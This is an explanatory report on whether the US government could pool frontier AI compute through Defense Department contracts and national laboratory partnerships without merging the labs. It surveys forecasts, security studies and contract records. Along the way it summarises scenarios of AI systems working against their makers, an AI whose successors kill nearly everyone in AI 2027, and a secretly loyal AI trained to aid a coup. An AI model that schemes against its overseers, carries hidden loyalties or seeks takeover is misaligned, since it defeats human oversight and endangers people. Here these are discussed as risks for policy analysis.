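# Pooling AI computing power through government contracts and national laboratory partnerships, without merging the labs

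## What a pooled national AI project is supposed to deliver

A national AI project is a proposed program in which the United States government would bring the country's leading AI companies together under unified direction to build the most advanced systems. It is often called an "AI Manhattan Project", after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. No such project exists, but the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation in November 2024. The Department of Energy has also compared AI to the Manhattan Project several times.

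Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, describe a national AI project with three features: the government starts it, companies pool their computing power, and spending reaches the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its peak. Private companies already spend on that scale. Apollo's peak share would come to about $244 billion a year today, and America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on data centers in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. But these companies are competitors, each spending for its own purposes, so a national project would now mostly add the pooling of their computing power.

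### What compute is for, and who has it

Compute means the chips and machine time used to train and run AI models. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024.

A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) needs compute for training, experiments and inference. In training, chips process huge amounts of text and practice problems and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its answers improve. Before a big training run, labs run smaller experiments to learn which methods are worth the money. Inference means running the finished model, for paying customers or for the lab's own researchers. Labs also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is material that one model writes for training the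 next.

The final training run takes up a small part of an AI lab's computing budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Serving customers is also a large cost. At Anthropic, it cost about $2.7 billion in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for developing models, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

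Most of these machines do not belong to the AI labs best known for using them. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google and Meta own their machines, but their AI labs share them with the rest of the company. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a good part of its own to choose what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-equipped labs at probably under half.

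xAI, now part of SpaceX, is an unusual case. It built its own data centers in Memphis, including Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet SpaceX now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic rents all of the older site, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

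Rival labs already sell each other computing time. Anyone who wants to merge the labs would also have to deal with the companies that lease them chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the new company would have many leases but own few chips.

### Why forecasters care about a lab's share

The fullest argument that a lab's share of world compute is decisive comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*. It is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI slipping out of human control, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April of that year. Dean guesses that the leading lab's use of its compute will shift like this:

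| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring the AIs | 2% | 4% |

The share of computing power that goes to experiments matters most. Research needs people with ideas and machine time to find out which ideas work. Once AI systems can do the work of the people, a lab can run as many researchers as it likes, and machine time becomes the bottleneck. Dean keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6% because any more of them would take chips they need for their experiments. In the story, the leading lab has a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before.

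A lab in that position can't overtake a rival by hiring. Chips are also slow to make. Dean expects the world's stock to grow about 2.25 times a year, with advanced packaging and memory as the limits. The simplest case for a merger is therefore that a lab in a hurry needs a larger share of the chips that already exist, and its domestic competitors own or lease the largest shares within reach.

Dean calls the breakdown in the table a best guess. Its 4% for experiments in 2024 looks low compared with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, although the two separate training from experiments slightly differently. If Epoch AI is right, labs wanted a lot of computing time for experiments well before AI did much of the research.

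A more serious reason to discount the argument is that it applies fully only after AI has taken over the research. A 2026 forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that AI tools were making engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It also attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more data. Chips still matter, because finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments. But the large share from algorithms means that a lab's knowledge is very valuable, and a merger that moved only hardware would leave much of that value behind.

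### The contingency plan in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues invent a company, OpenBrain, to stand for whichever American lab is ahead. Its American rivals trail by three to nine months, and a Chinese company called DeepCent trails by about six months.

China consolidates first, in stages. From early 2026 its AI companies share only ideas, because each is still finishing its own work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers, so that one campus might train a new model while another runs experiments. Even then, much of the country's compute stays outside the pool, either running services like social media feeds or scattered over many small sites.

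The US government first becomes involved in late 2026, when the Defense Department hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. It uses an other transaction agreement, a flexible federal contract exempt from most procurement rules. In February 2027 someone in the cabinet raises nationalization. The President's advisers from the technology industry warn that this would ruin a productive company, and the President settles for adding security requirements to the contract.

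Officials draw up the merger plan in August 2027, in case America's lead comes under threat. By then AI is visibly doing most of the AI research, and the White House is frightened. The government would use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. Among other things, this 1950 law lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. OpenBrain's share of world compute would rise from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent would have 10%. According to a footnote, resistance from the chief executives would create "a huge political and legal nightmare", and the government might win their cooperation by bringing them into the project.

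The plan turns out differently in the two endings. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The government amends its contract to create a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the committee votes on whether to keep using the model.

In the "race" ending the vote is to carry on, and *AI 2027* never returns to the merger. The plan was for a threatened lead, and the lead grows, from two months to three. (The model's successors go on to kill nearly everyone in 2030, so this is hardly an advertisement for leaving the companies alone.)

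In the "slowdown" ending the committee votes to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts the suspect model down and spends October training a safer, weaker one, while DeepCent catches up. With the lead now in danger, the President negotiates a version of the plan in November. The heads of the other companies want to keep some power and don't trust OpenBrain's safety record, so they agree to what the story calls "soft nationalization". The President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their leaders accept token payments rather than sue, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governing structure that the President oversees. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute reaches 50%. American companies hold 70% in total, but the remaining 20 points are in small clusters, run critical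 services, or would be too hard to bring up to the necessary security standard.

The best-known merger in AI forecasting goes through because everyone who could block it consents. In August the plan is to take the data centers, but by November the owners are selling them for next to nothing. This relies heavily on the goodwill of five executives, and the story leaves out the cloud providers. A lab can't sell machines it rents, so Amazon or Microsoft would also have to agree, and would presumably want more than a token payment.

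The merger also adds less speed than one might expect. By February 2028, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, but its AI multiplies the pace of research by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage partly because OpenBrain chose a safer design and the two countries are sabotaging each other. But the extra compute mainly lets OpenBrain be more cautious. It can stop, rebuild its model in a form that people can inspect, and still finish ahead.

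In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus says the Vice President has read the scenario and reminds readers that all of it is fiction. One of its creators has since pushed its dates back. Kokotajlo and colleagues had warned from the start that everything after 2026 was much less grounded than the earlier part. The later dates do little to weaken the scenario's reasoning about compute, which was always better supported than its politics.

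### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund, had made a similar forecast a year earlier in his long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, predicts that Washington will not leave superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to startups. Fortune (2025) compares the essay's intent to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which aimed to alert American leaders to the Soviet threat.

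Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber "around 26/27 or so", after a frightening demonstration such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems without human help. Officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI. He expected such a project to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed.

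The chapter leaves the Project's legal form more open than its reputation suggests. Aschenbrenner writes that the Project need not be literal nationalization (though it might be) and expects "a more suave orchestration". The labs might have a relationship with the Defense Department like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The big cloud providers, the labs and the government might instead set up a joint venture, "perhaps via defense contracting or similar", or the labs might "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). Congress would probably have to take part, because of the money involved and as a check on the executive, and he proposes in a footnote that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials. He leaves the details as "a story for another day".

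These are very different arrangements. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are separate companies that compete for the same contracts, keep their own engineers, and sell to other customers. The Project could consist of contracts if that kind of relationship is enough, but contracts would not be nearly enough if it requires "a functioning merged lab", a phrase from later in the same chapter. Aschenbrenner doesn't choose between the two, and his argument doesn't really depend on the choice, because it is about what the government must be able to do. The government needs a chain of command that doesn't end with a chief executive, and it needs to keep Chinese spies away from the model weights. It must be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing labs cannot easily do one at a time. It should also gather the best scientists and "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that do most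 AI work).

The chapter acknowledges that the government might handle this badly. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in a 1939 letter, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Judging by that precedent, we can infer little from a slow start in Washington about where things will end up. By the middle of 2026, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and giving the government early access, and senior officials had reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The government was then much more involved than in 2024 but had not merged the labs, and the window Aschenbrenner gave runs until 2028.

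### What a merger would pool

Across the two forecasts, the merger is a means to five ends. Any proposed replacement should have to address each of them.

1. Access to the best models. The people doing the national work can use the most capable system that any of the companies has, including systems not yet on sale. In *AI 2027* the most important models spend months inside OpenBrain before the public hears of them.
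2. Machine time. Chips that now serve other purposes go to the project, in large amounts and when it needs them.
3. One training and research program. The pooled chips work through a common plan, where separate labs would each run much the same experiments and each train their own version of much the same model.
4. Shared know-how. Methods, datasets, results (including the failures) and the people who understand them cross company lines.
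5. Direction. Someone can decide what comes first and make it stick when a company would prefer otherwise. In both forecasts the hardest such decision is to slow down.

The expected benefits of a pooled project can come separately. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 transfers a very large amount of computing time between rivals but provides none of the other benefits. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the biggest project four to five times the compute and bring future training runs forward by about a year. That is a reasonable benchmark for an agreement that keeps the labs separate.

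This list leaves out security because it is better treated as a condition on every arrangement than as a benefit of pooling. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project could work, found severe weaknesses that the country has to fix whether or not it launches one, including a reliance on Chinese-made data center components. A merged lab that used those components would be just as exposed, and perhaps a more tempting target.

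Three kinds of arrangement might deliver parts of the list while the companies stay separate. Under defense contracts, the Defense Department pays labs for the use of their models and for help adapting them to military work. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* mentions one of several such deals, Google's agreement allowing "all lawful uses". Laboratory partnerships connect AI companies with the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which have supercomputers, scientific data and thousands of scientists. The main program for these partnerships is the Genesis Mission, which an executive order launched in November 2025 to build a shared AI platform for science. Reserved capacity is compute that a provider must hold for the government, or hand over on demand, on terms agreed beforehand. OpenAI has made the underlying argument in a letter on "strategic compute", saying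 that to defend itself against AI-assisted hacking, the country needs both the strongest defensive models and secure machines to run them on.

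## Three views on whether agreements can replace a merger

The officials who sign agreements with AI companies tend to think the government can assemble what it needs from many suppliers. Some security researchers think a national project is only worth having if one authority controls all of it. Some people don't want American AI development combined, so they see whatever an agreement leaves unpooled as an advantage.

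### The case for many suppliers

The officials are defending scientific research programs at the Energy Department and military software programs at the Defense Department. These programs have narrower aims than a national AI project, but the officials' reasoning also applies to such a project.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at a conference in May 2026 that the government would neither design nor build the biggest new machines, because it and industry have "different strengths and different weaknesses". The alternative, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), is a business deal that suits both sides and doesn't take "a long process" to reach. A White House order of November 2025 had already told the Energy Secretary to set up standard ways of working with outside partners that have advanced AI, data or computing power. Within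 about six months the department had agreements with 24 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

Speed is the best argument for using agreements instead of a merger. A merger needs the consent of many parties, but a national laboratory needs only one willing partner. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is leasing its new Lux supercomputer instead of buying it, and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. Gina Tourassi, who oversees computing there, told GovCIO Media that the Genesis Mission had brought together the resources to have Lux running by July 2026.

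Oak Ridge leads the American Science Cloud, which links the department's computers, datasets and AI models, but Tourassi insists that "we do not dictate how science is done". Scientists will like that, though a merged lab would exist largely to direct research.

The Defense Department's argument is about dependence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and technology, traces this concern to January 2026, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense software company, whether the raid had involved Anthropic's AI. Anthropic calls the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. According to Fortune (2026), he began to wonder what would happen in the next operation if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened".

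By May he was calling it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The department had by then signed up makers of open-source and proprietary models, along with cloud providers, for work on classified networks. Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Officials said they wanted to prevent "vendor lock", where a customer can't leave a supplier because switching costs too much. In an interview published by Defense One (2026), an Oracle executive said officials were also asking cloud providers to make their systems connect easily with one another.

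This goes further than saying that agreements can match a merger. On Michael's reasoning a merged lab would be worse, because the country would have a single supplier of frontier AI and nobody else to call if that supplier refused. Having several also gives the government bargaining power. Within hours of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

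Advocates of a merger can answer that a supplier can't refuse the government if the government directs it. The Pentagon's argument therefore counts against a merged private company much more than against a public project. In *AI 2027* the President oversees the merged lab, which addresses refusals by the company, though not necessarily refusals by the AI.

Keeping several interchangeable suppliers also uses up computing power, because each has to train its own frontier model. A merger is supposed to end that duplication. Even then, the suppliers may not be interchangeable. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026) reported that in March Michael was fairly sure other labs' models could replace Anthropic's Claude within the six months the President had allowed. But Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that they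 thought Anthropic's tools were superior and that they were reluctant to give them up. By May the government had drafted policies that would let agencies use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which Michael himself described as the start of an era of AI-powered cyber operations.

The labs' reasons for signing are also in some doubt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed its Pentagon deal, and said it had wanted to calm an escalating dispute. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) notes that the dispute had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing an AI lab. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), a source acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. If companies agree quickly because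 they fear something worse, then the threat of a takeover accounts for some of the cooperation that officials credit to flexible deals.

### The case for one secure project

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, gives the fullest argument that security can't be achieved piecemeal. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and lab researchers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Much of the evidence is anonymous, and many passages are blacked out in the published version, so outsiders can't check much of it.

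They argue first that knowledge spreads easily. Researchers told them that a single insight about algorithms could let a rival train a frontier model ten times as efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Preventing that would mean vetting employees' families and travel, monitoring their communications and inspecting their phones. A lab that did this alone would slow down, lose recruits and fall behind less careful competitors. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders had made this calculation and expected, at most, a minor penalty from the government. A government contract with one lab wouldn't change the incentives for the others.

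The buildings are vulnerable too. The Harrises toured a working AI data center with former special forces operators, who identified a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion facility for six months or more. Sabotage can also lead to theft, because if an enemy disables the one well-protected site, the project must either stop or move its work to a weaker site, where the model weights are easier to steal. Several teams had looked into whether an existing data center could reach the necessary standard, and their preliminary conclusion was that it could not.

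The Harrises want a new data center, far from cities, with security designed in from the start. They also want the project to work with an intelligence operation that disrupts rival programs abroad, which no company can supply under contract.

Taken literally, this argument also counts against most mergers. If existing data centers can't be made secure, a government that took over all of them would own a vast number of chips in buildings unfit for its most secret work. It could move the chips, but some critical equipment for new sites is on back order for years. A merger could still put all the researchers under one set of rules, which may be more valuable than controlling the chips.

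The Harrises don't trust the government to run the project either. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some in government, expected the government to manage the daily work badly because it can't keep up with frontier AI. The Harrises want one department, probably Energy, to supervise the project, including its security, its control of the AI and its chain of command. The labs would supply the expertise in a public-private partnership. Private investors would keep paying to make the models more capable, in return for profits from any model that is safe to sell, and the government would pay for the security and oversight that investors neglect.

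The report is therefore an odd one to cite in support of a merger. It doesn't choose between nationalization, contracts and looser incentives, and its practical proposal is close to a very demanding contract. The proposal differs from Wright and Michael's position mainly in its terms, which are unlike those of a quick business deal. It would let the government vet employees, talk to researchers without going through company executives, and halt development when something goes wrong.

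Some advocates worry less about spies. The most official is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, share its ambition but think the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) They prefer the Apollo program, which they call a whole-of-society initiative. In Apollo, NASA set the goal and the schedule, while contractors such as Grumman and North American Aviation built the spacecraft and remained separate companies.

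The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), proposes compensating them with $20 and bus fare. Ackerman objects to the companies' growing place inside the security state, so even a defense contract that worked perfectly would make matters worse in his view.

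Another argument for one project is that it would reduce the risk of an accident. A reader made this argument in the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of a skeptical paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The reader compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are AIs that do what their makers intend and others are AIs that don't. More projects mean more draws. If each draw carries a 5% risk of a dangerous AI, five independent projects carry a combined risk of about 23%. The reader thinks a safe draw a few months earlier doesn't help much, because destroying or extorting humanity is easier than protecting it.

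One of the paper's authors replied that a single good project might save the rest. A responsible lab could find a reliable way to make AI safe, or produce convincing evidence that the usual training methods make it dangerous. The author would rather have five projects of which two have solved the problem than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader answered that sharing a solution means giving valuable secrets to competitors, which companies had lately shown little inclination to do. This is a fair reply, and it makes the argument partly about know-how, because having several separate projects is much less worrying if companies share safety methods.

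The same discussion gives an example in which spies have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, they must divide their effort, so their chance against each falls to, say, 33%. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21%.

The figures are invented, as the commenter admits, and the calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. The Harrises report that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controller chips that manage servers from the inside, and these are used in data centers throughout the industry. An attack through such a part might work on all three labs or on none, in which case having three labs is little worse than having one. But attacks through people would differ from lab to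 lab, and for those the calculation is a reasonable guide.

Forethought's side also questioned whether the safest arrangement is the right standard, since multiple projects only need security that is good enough. One author expected the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps to the fifth, which requires resisting the top-priority operations of the most capable states. But if the Harrises are right about existing buildings, each of those projects would need its own new site.

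### The case against pooling

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, argues that a government can have the military benefits of AI without taking over the industry. Tabarrok accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises, including a hundredfold increase in spending and AI that can do every intellectual job. But the same reasoning, Tabarrok points out, would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity, which every tank and missile factory depends on, and no such project happened. Governments are ordinary customers for electricity, steel and computers, and often not the largest ones.

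Tabarrok argues that only the last stages of production need secrecy. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and electric power, but knowing how those work doesn't enable anyone to build a B-2, so the government can leave the early stages open and guard the last few. Tabarrok thinks AI is similar because a general model needs added software and context to be much use for a particular job. For example, in 2024 GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a well-known programming test, while Devin, a product that adds tools to a model, solved 14% to 23%. On this view, the military can buy "intelligence on tap" and keep its own plans and data secret, as it already knows how to do.

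One reader who worked at an AI startup thought this had the hard and easy parts backwards. A few engineers there had built effective software of that kind in a few months. The expensive step is training the model on a huge cluster of chips, which produces a file that a spy can copy. This makes AI more like a nuclear weapon, where enriching the uranium is the hard part, than like a bomber.

Events since then have favored the critics. Officials wanted Mythos in 2026 because of what it could do in cyber operations, and losing such a model would be dangerous even if no military contractor had worked on it. But this shows only that the government has to protect the model, which it could do by setting security rules for several companies, as it does for firms that build bombers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Common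 Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* criticizes the Energy Department for using such an analogy as a slogan, on the grounds that the Manhattan Project is a warning about science in the service of state power.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a more careful case. Davidson and Hadshar call development centralized when only one project does pre-training, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data. Neither contracts with several labs nor strict rules about who may start a big training run count as centralization under this definition. They say the effects of centralizing are very unclear and that no one should feel confident it would be good. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good.

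They accept that combining the West's compute would, on its own, speed up American AI, and that this could improve safety. A bigger lead over China would give the United States room to slow down at the dangerous stage, so hurrying early might mean less racing overall. But several things could cancel the gain. China might merge its own labs in response, and do it more efficiently. A single American project would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might also try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And a government that had merged its labs to beat China could find it politically hard to stop, however far ahead it was. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects that a unified project could give up some of its lead for safety.

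The paper doesn't quantify any of these effects. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would bring future training runs forward by about a year. Five companies with different chips, software and managers could lose much of that year just by reorganizing, so even a reasonably competent bureaucracy could use up the advantage.

Readers used historical examples to argue about whether centralizing would slow progress. One thought it would slow progress greatly, and that this was the most important consideration. When asked about the Manhattan Project, this reader said it sped up work because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before. The reader thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison. In this account, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one design, the doughnut-shaped tokamak, won most of the government money by arguing for a few very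 large machines. Progress then became very slow. Others objected that the magnets, materials and computers of the time weren't good enough, so fusion may have centralized because it was hard. But another reader estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which suggests that the field could have tried them sooner.

AI in 2026 does look more like fusion in the 1960s in that several well-funded groups are already at work. But they are mostly pursuing similar methods, so a merger might reduce variety less than it did in fusion. One example with a disputed cause is weak evidence in any case.

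If a merger delayed AI, the delay might be welcome because it would leave more time to learn how to make AI safe. Davidson called this position reasonable but didn't share it, because bureaucracy slows everything, including safety work, and makes people worse at their jobs.

Forethought leans against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any lab has now, and the rivals best able to detect and expose misconduct would be gone. It would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, because it wouldn't have to compete for the President's attention as five labs do. All of this would make a coup easier. For example, a small group might train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and there would be no independent experts of equal skill to notice.

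A merged lab could have rules against such things. Forethought objects that the rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and that a project with enormous power could later drop them. The Harrises similarly warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project might hold more power than any leader in history, and they want checks in place before it begins. Another reader of the Forethought paper started drafting a similar comparison but gave it up after considering whom President Trump might put in charge.

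*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, compares a single successful project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that lets its owner rule the world. But it concedes that many separate projects might find it harder to keep safety standards high. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, makes no such concession. It treats calls to manage or own AI centrally as something that accompanies every technological revolution.

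The Forethought paper argues less firmly for a particular number of labs. In a later exchange under the paper, its defender had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. The paper suggests some arrangements in between. A central project could do only pre-training and safety tests, then give many companies access to models nearly as good as its best, for them to adapt and sell. Or the labs could stay separate, but each would need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. A leading lab might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

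These are agreements of a kind, and they would pool more than the Energy Department's deals seem designed to. They could also concentrate power, because a government that had strict enough contracts with every lab might direct the whole industry without merging the labs. Under Forethought's definition, that would still be several projects.

### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about values. A person who fears a coup more than a Chinese lead won't change sides because a contract is well drafted. But much of the disagreement is about facts.

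1. What do the agreements oblige suppliers to provide? The signed terms should show this. If they state an amount of machine time, a delivery date, which models they cover (including unreleased ones) and what happens if the supplier doesn't deliver, the government has something it can plan around. If they record a wish to cooperate, or sell the same service that other customers get, then the people who say agreements pool nothing are right about those agreements.

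2. Do the agreements hold under strain? The useful cases are those in which a supplier and the government wanted different things. One would look at who gave way, whether the service continued in the meantime, and how long a replacement took to do the job equally well. Michael's confidence that six months would be enough is a prediction that events can test.

3. Are the amounts large enough to matter? This needs a count, in H100-equivalents, of the compute that agreements make available for national work, set against what a leading lab uses and what Berg and Ho expect a full consolidation to add. If agreements add only a few percent, they can't do much for frontier training, however good their terms are.

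4. Can scattered machines work as one? A convincing yes would be a frontier-sized model trained across several companies' sites at close to normal speed. The links would also have to be safe, and here *America's Superintelligence Project* is not quite consistent. Intelligence specialists told its authors that connections between distant campuses would be too vulnerable to be viable, yet a later passage recommends constant monitoring of the fiber if the project has to spread out. Jobs that divide into separate pieces, such as running many copies of a finished model, need much less from the connections, so the answer may differ from one use to another.

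5. Will rival labs share know-how? Joint statements and published safety papers are weak evidence, because they give away little that a competitor would pay for. Stronger evidence would be a lab handing a rival a training method, a dataset or the results of a failed experiment that it could have kept to itself. If labs do this only when the government orders them to, then sharing depends on somebody having the authority to give the order.

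## What the Defense Department's contracts with AI labs buy

Since mid-2025, the Defense Department has paid four labs to develop prototypes, extended most of those deals to classified networks, and announced classified-network agreements with eight companies at once. This section starts with the prototype contracts because journalists sued for the paperwork and got much of it.

### Four contracts and $8 million

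OpenAI signed its contract in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. Each contract is an other transaction agreement for prototypes, worth up to $200 million, so the department is paying for trial versions of new tools. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the department wanted to use the companies' "technology and talent" to build agentic workflows, in which an AI carries out a series of steps on its own.

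The Department of Defense initially committed about one percent of the $800 million combined ceiling on its contracts with four AI labs. Its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, the company that signed for xAI. OpenAI's contract began with the same sum, bringing the initial total to just under $8 million. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted at the time that the department would reach $800 million only if it exercised every option, which wasn't guaranteed.

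Only OpenAI's contract has a recent public record. *HQ08832590012*, its entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts, shows that by March 31, 2026, the total had risen by one dollar to $1,999,999 and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) still show the original sum, but they date from August 2025 and wouldn't reflect any later payments.

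The extra dollar is odd, because a month earlier OpenAI had signed a major amendment that took its models onto classified networks. Either the amendment came with almost no new money, or the money went through a channel that doesn't appear in the public record. The second is quite possible. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the federal spending website, and that the government has been phasing out anonymous access to the older database that did list them. Poulson also found a separate $3.5 million contract for OpenAI to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Hardly anyone had noticed this contract, although it was about 75% larger than the sum committed under the $200 million award.

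### What the labs agreed to do

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The papers cover the original four contracts and later amendments, and the government heavily redacted many of them.

Under the contracts, the labs mainly build prototypes that help the military fight, make decisions, analyze intelligence and manage supplies. The Intercept reports that these prototypes became the basis of the tools the department now runs on its classified networks. A clause in all four contracts also sets up a continuing exchange of information.

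The labs give the department access to their best language models. They also brief it on how their models perform, how people use them and where they expect the technology to go, and they comment on the department's AI strategy. Google also briefs officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the department may give the labs benchmark datasets (test problems drawn from military work), its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. The contracts' stated purpose is to refine frontier models for uses such as cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

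Engineers and policy experts from each company also take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. The labs must also provide the department with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what dangers the next models might bring, so that new abilities don't surprise the military.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. Khlaaf thinks their forecasts have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit them, such as an arms race, and that the department would do better with independent assessments. That seems partly right, but an outsider can't easily assess a model that only its maker has seen, and the department says it wants this clause for early warning about unreleased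 models. A national project would avoid the problem because it would have the models itself. Under these contracts, the department hears about coming models from the people building them and has to judge how candid they are.

The Intercept's description of the contracts covers models, prototypes, briefings, seminars and staff. It hardly mentions computing time and gives no quantity of chips or hours. In its July 2025 announcement, the department treated compute as a separate purchase that it would pursue with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government.

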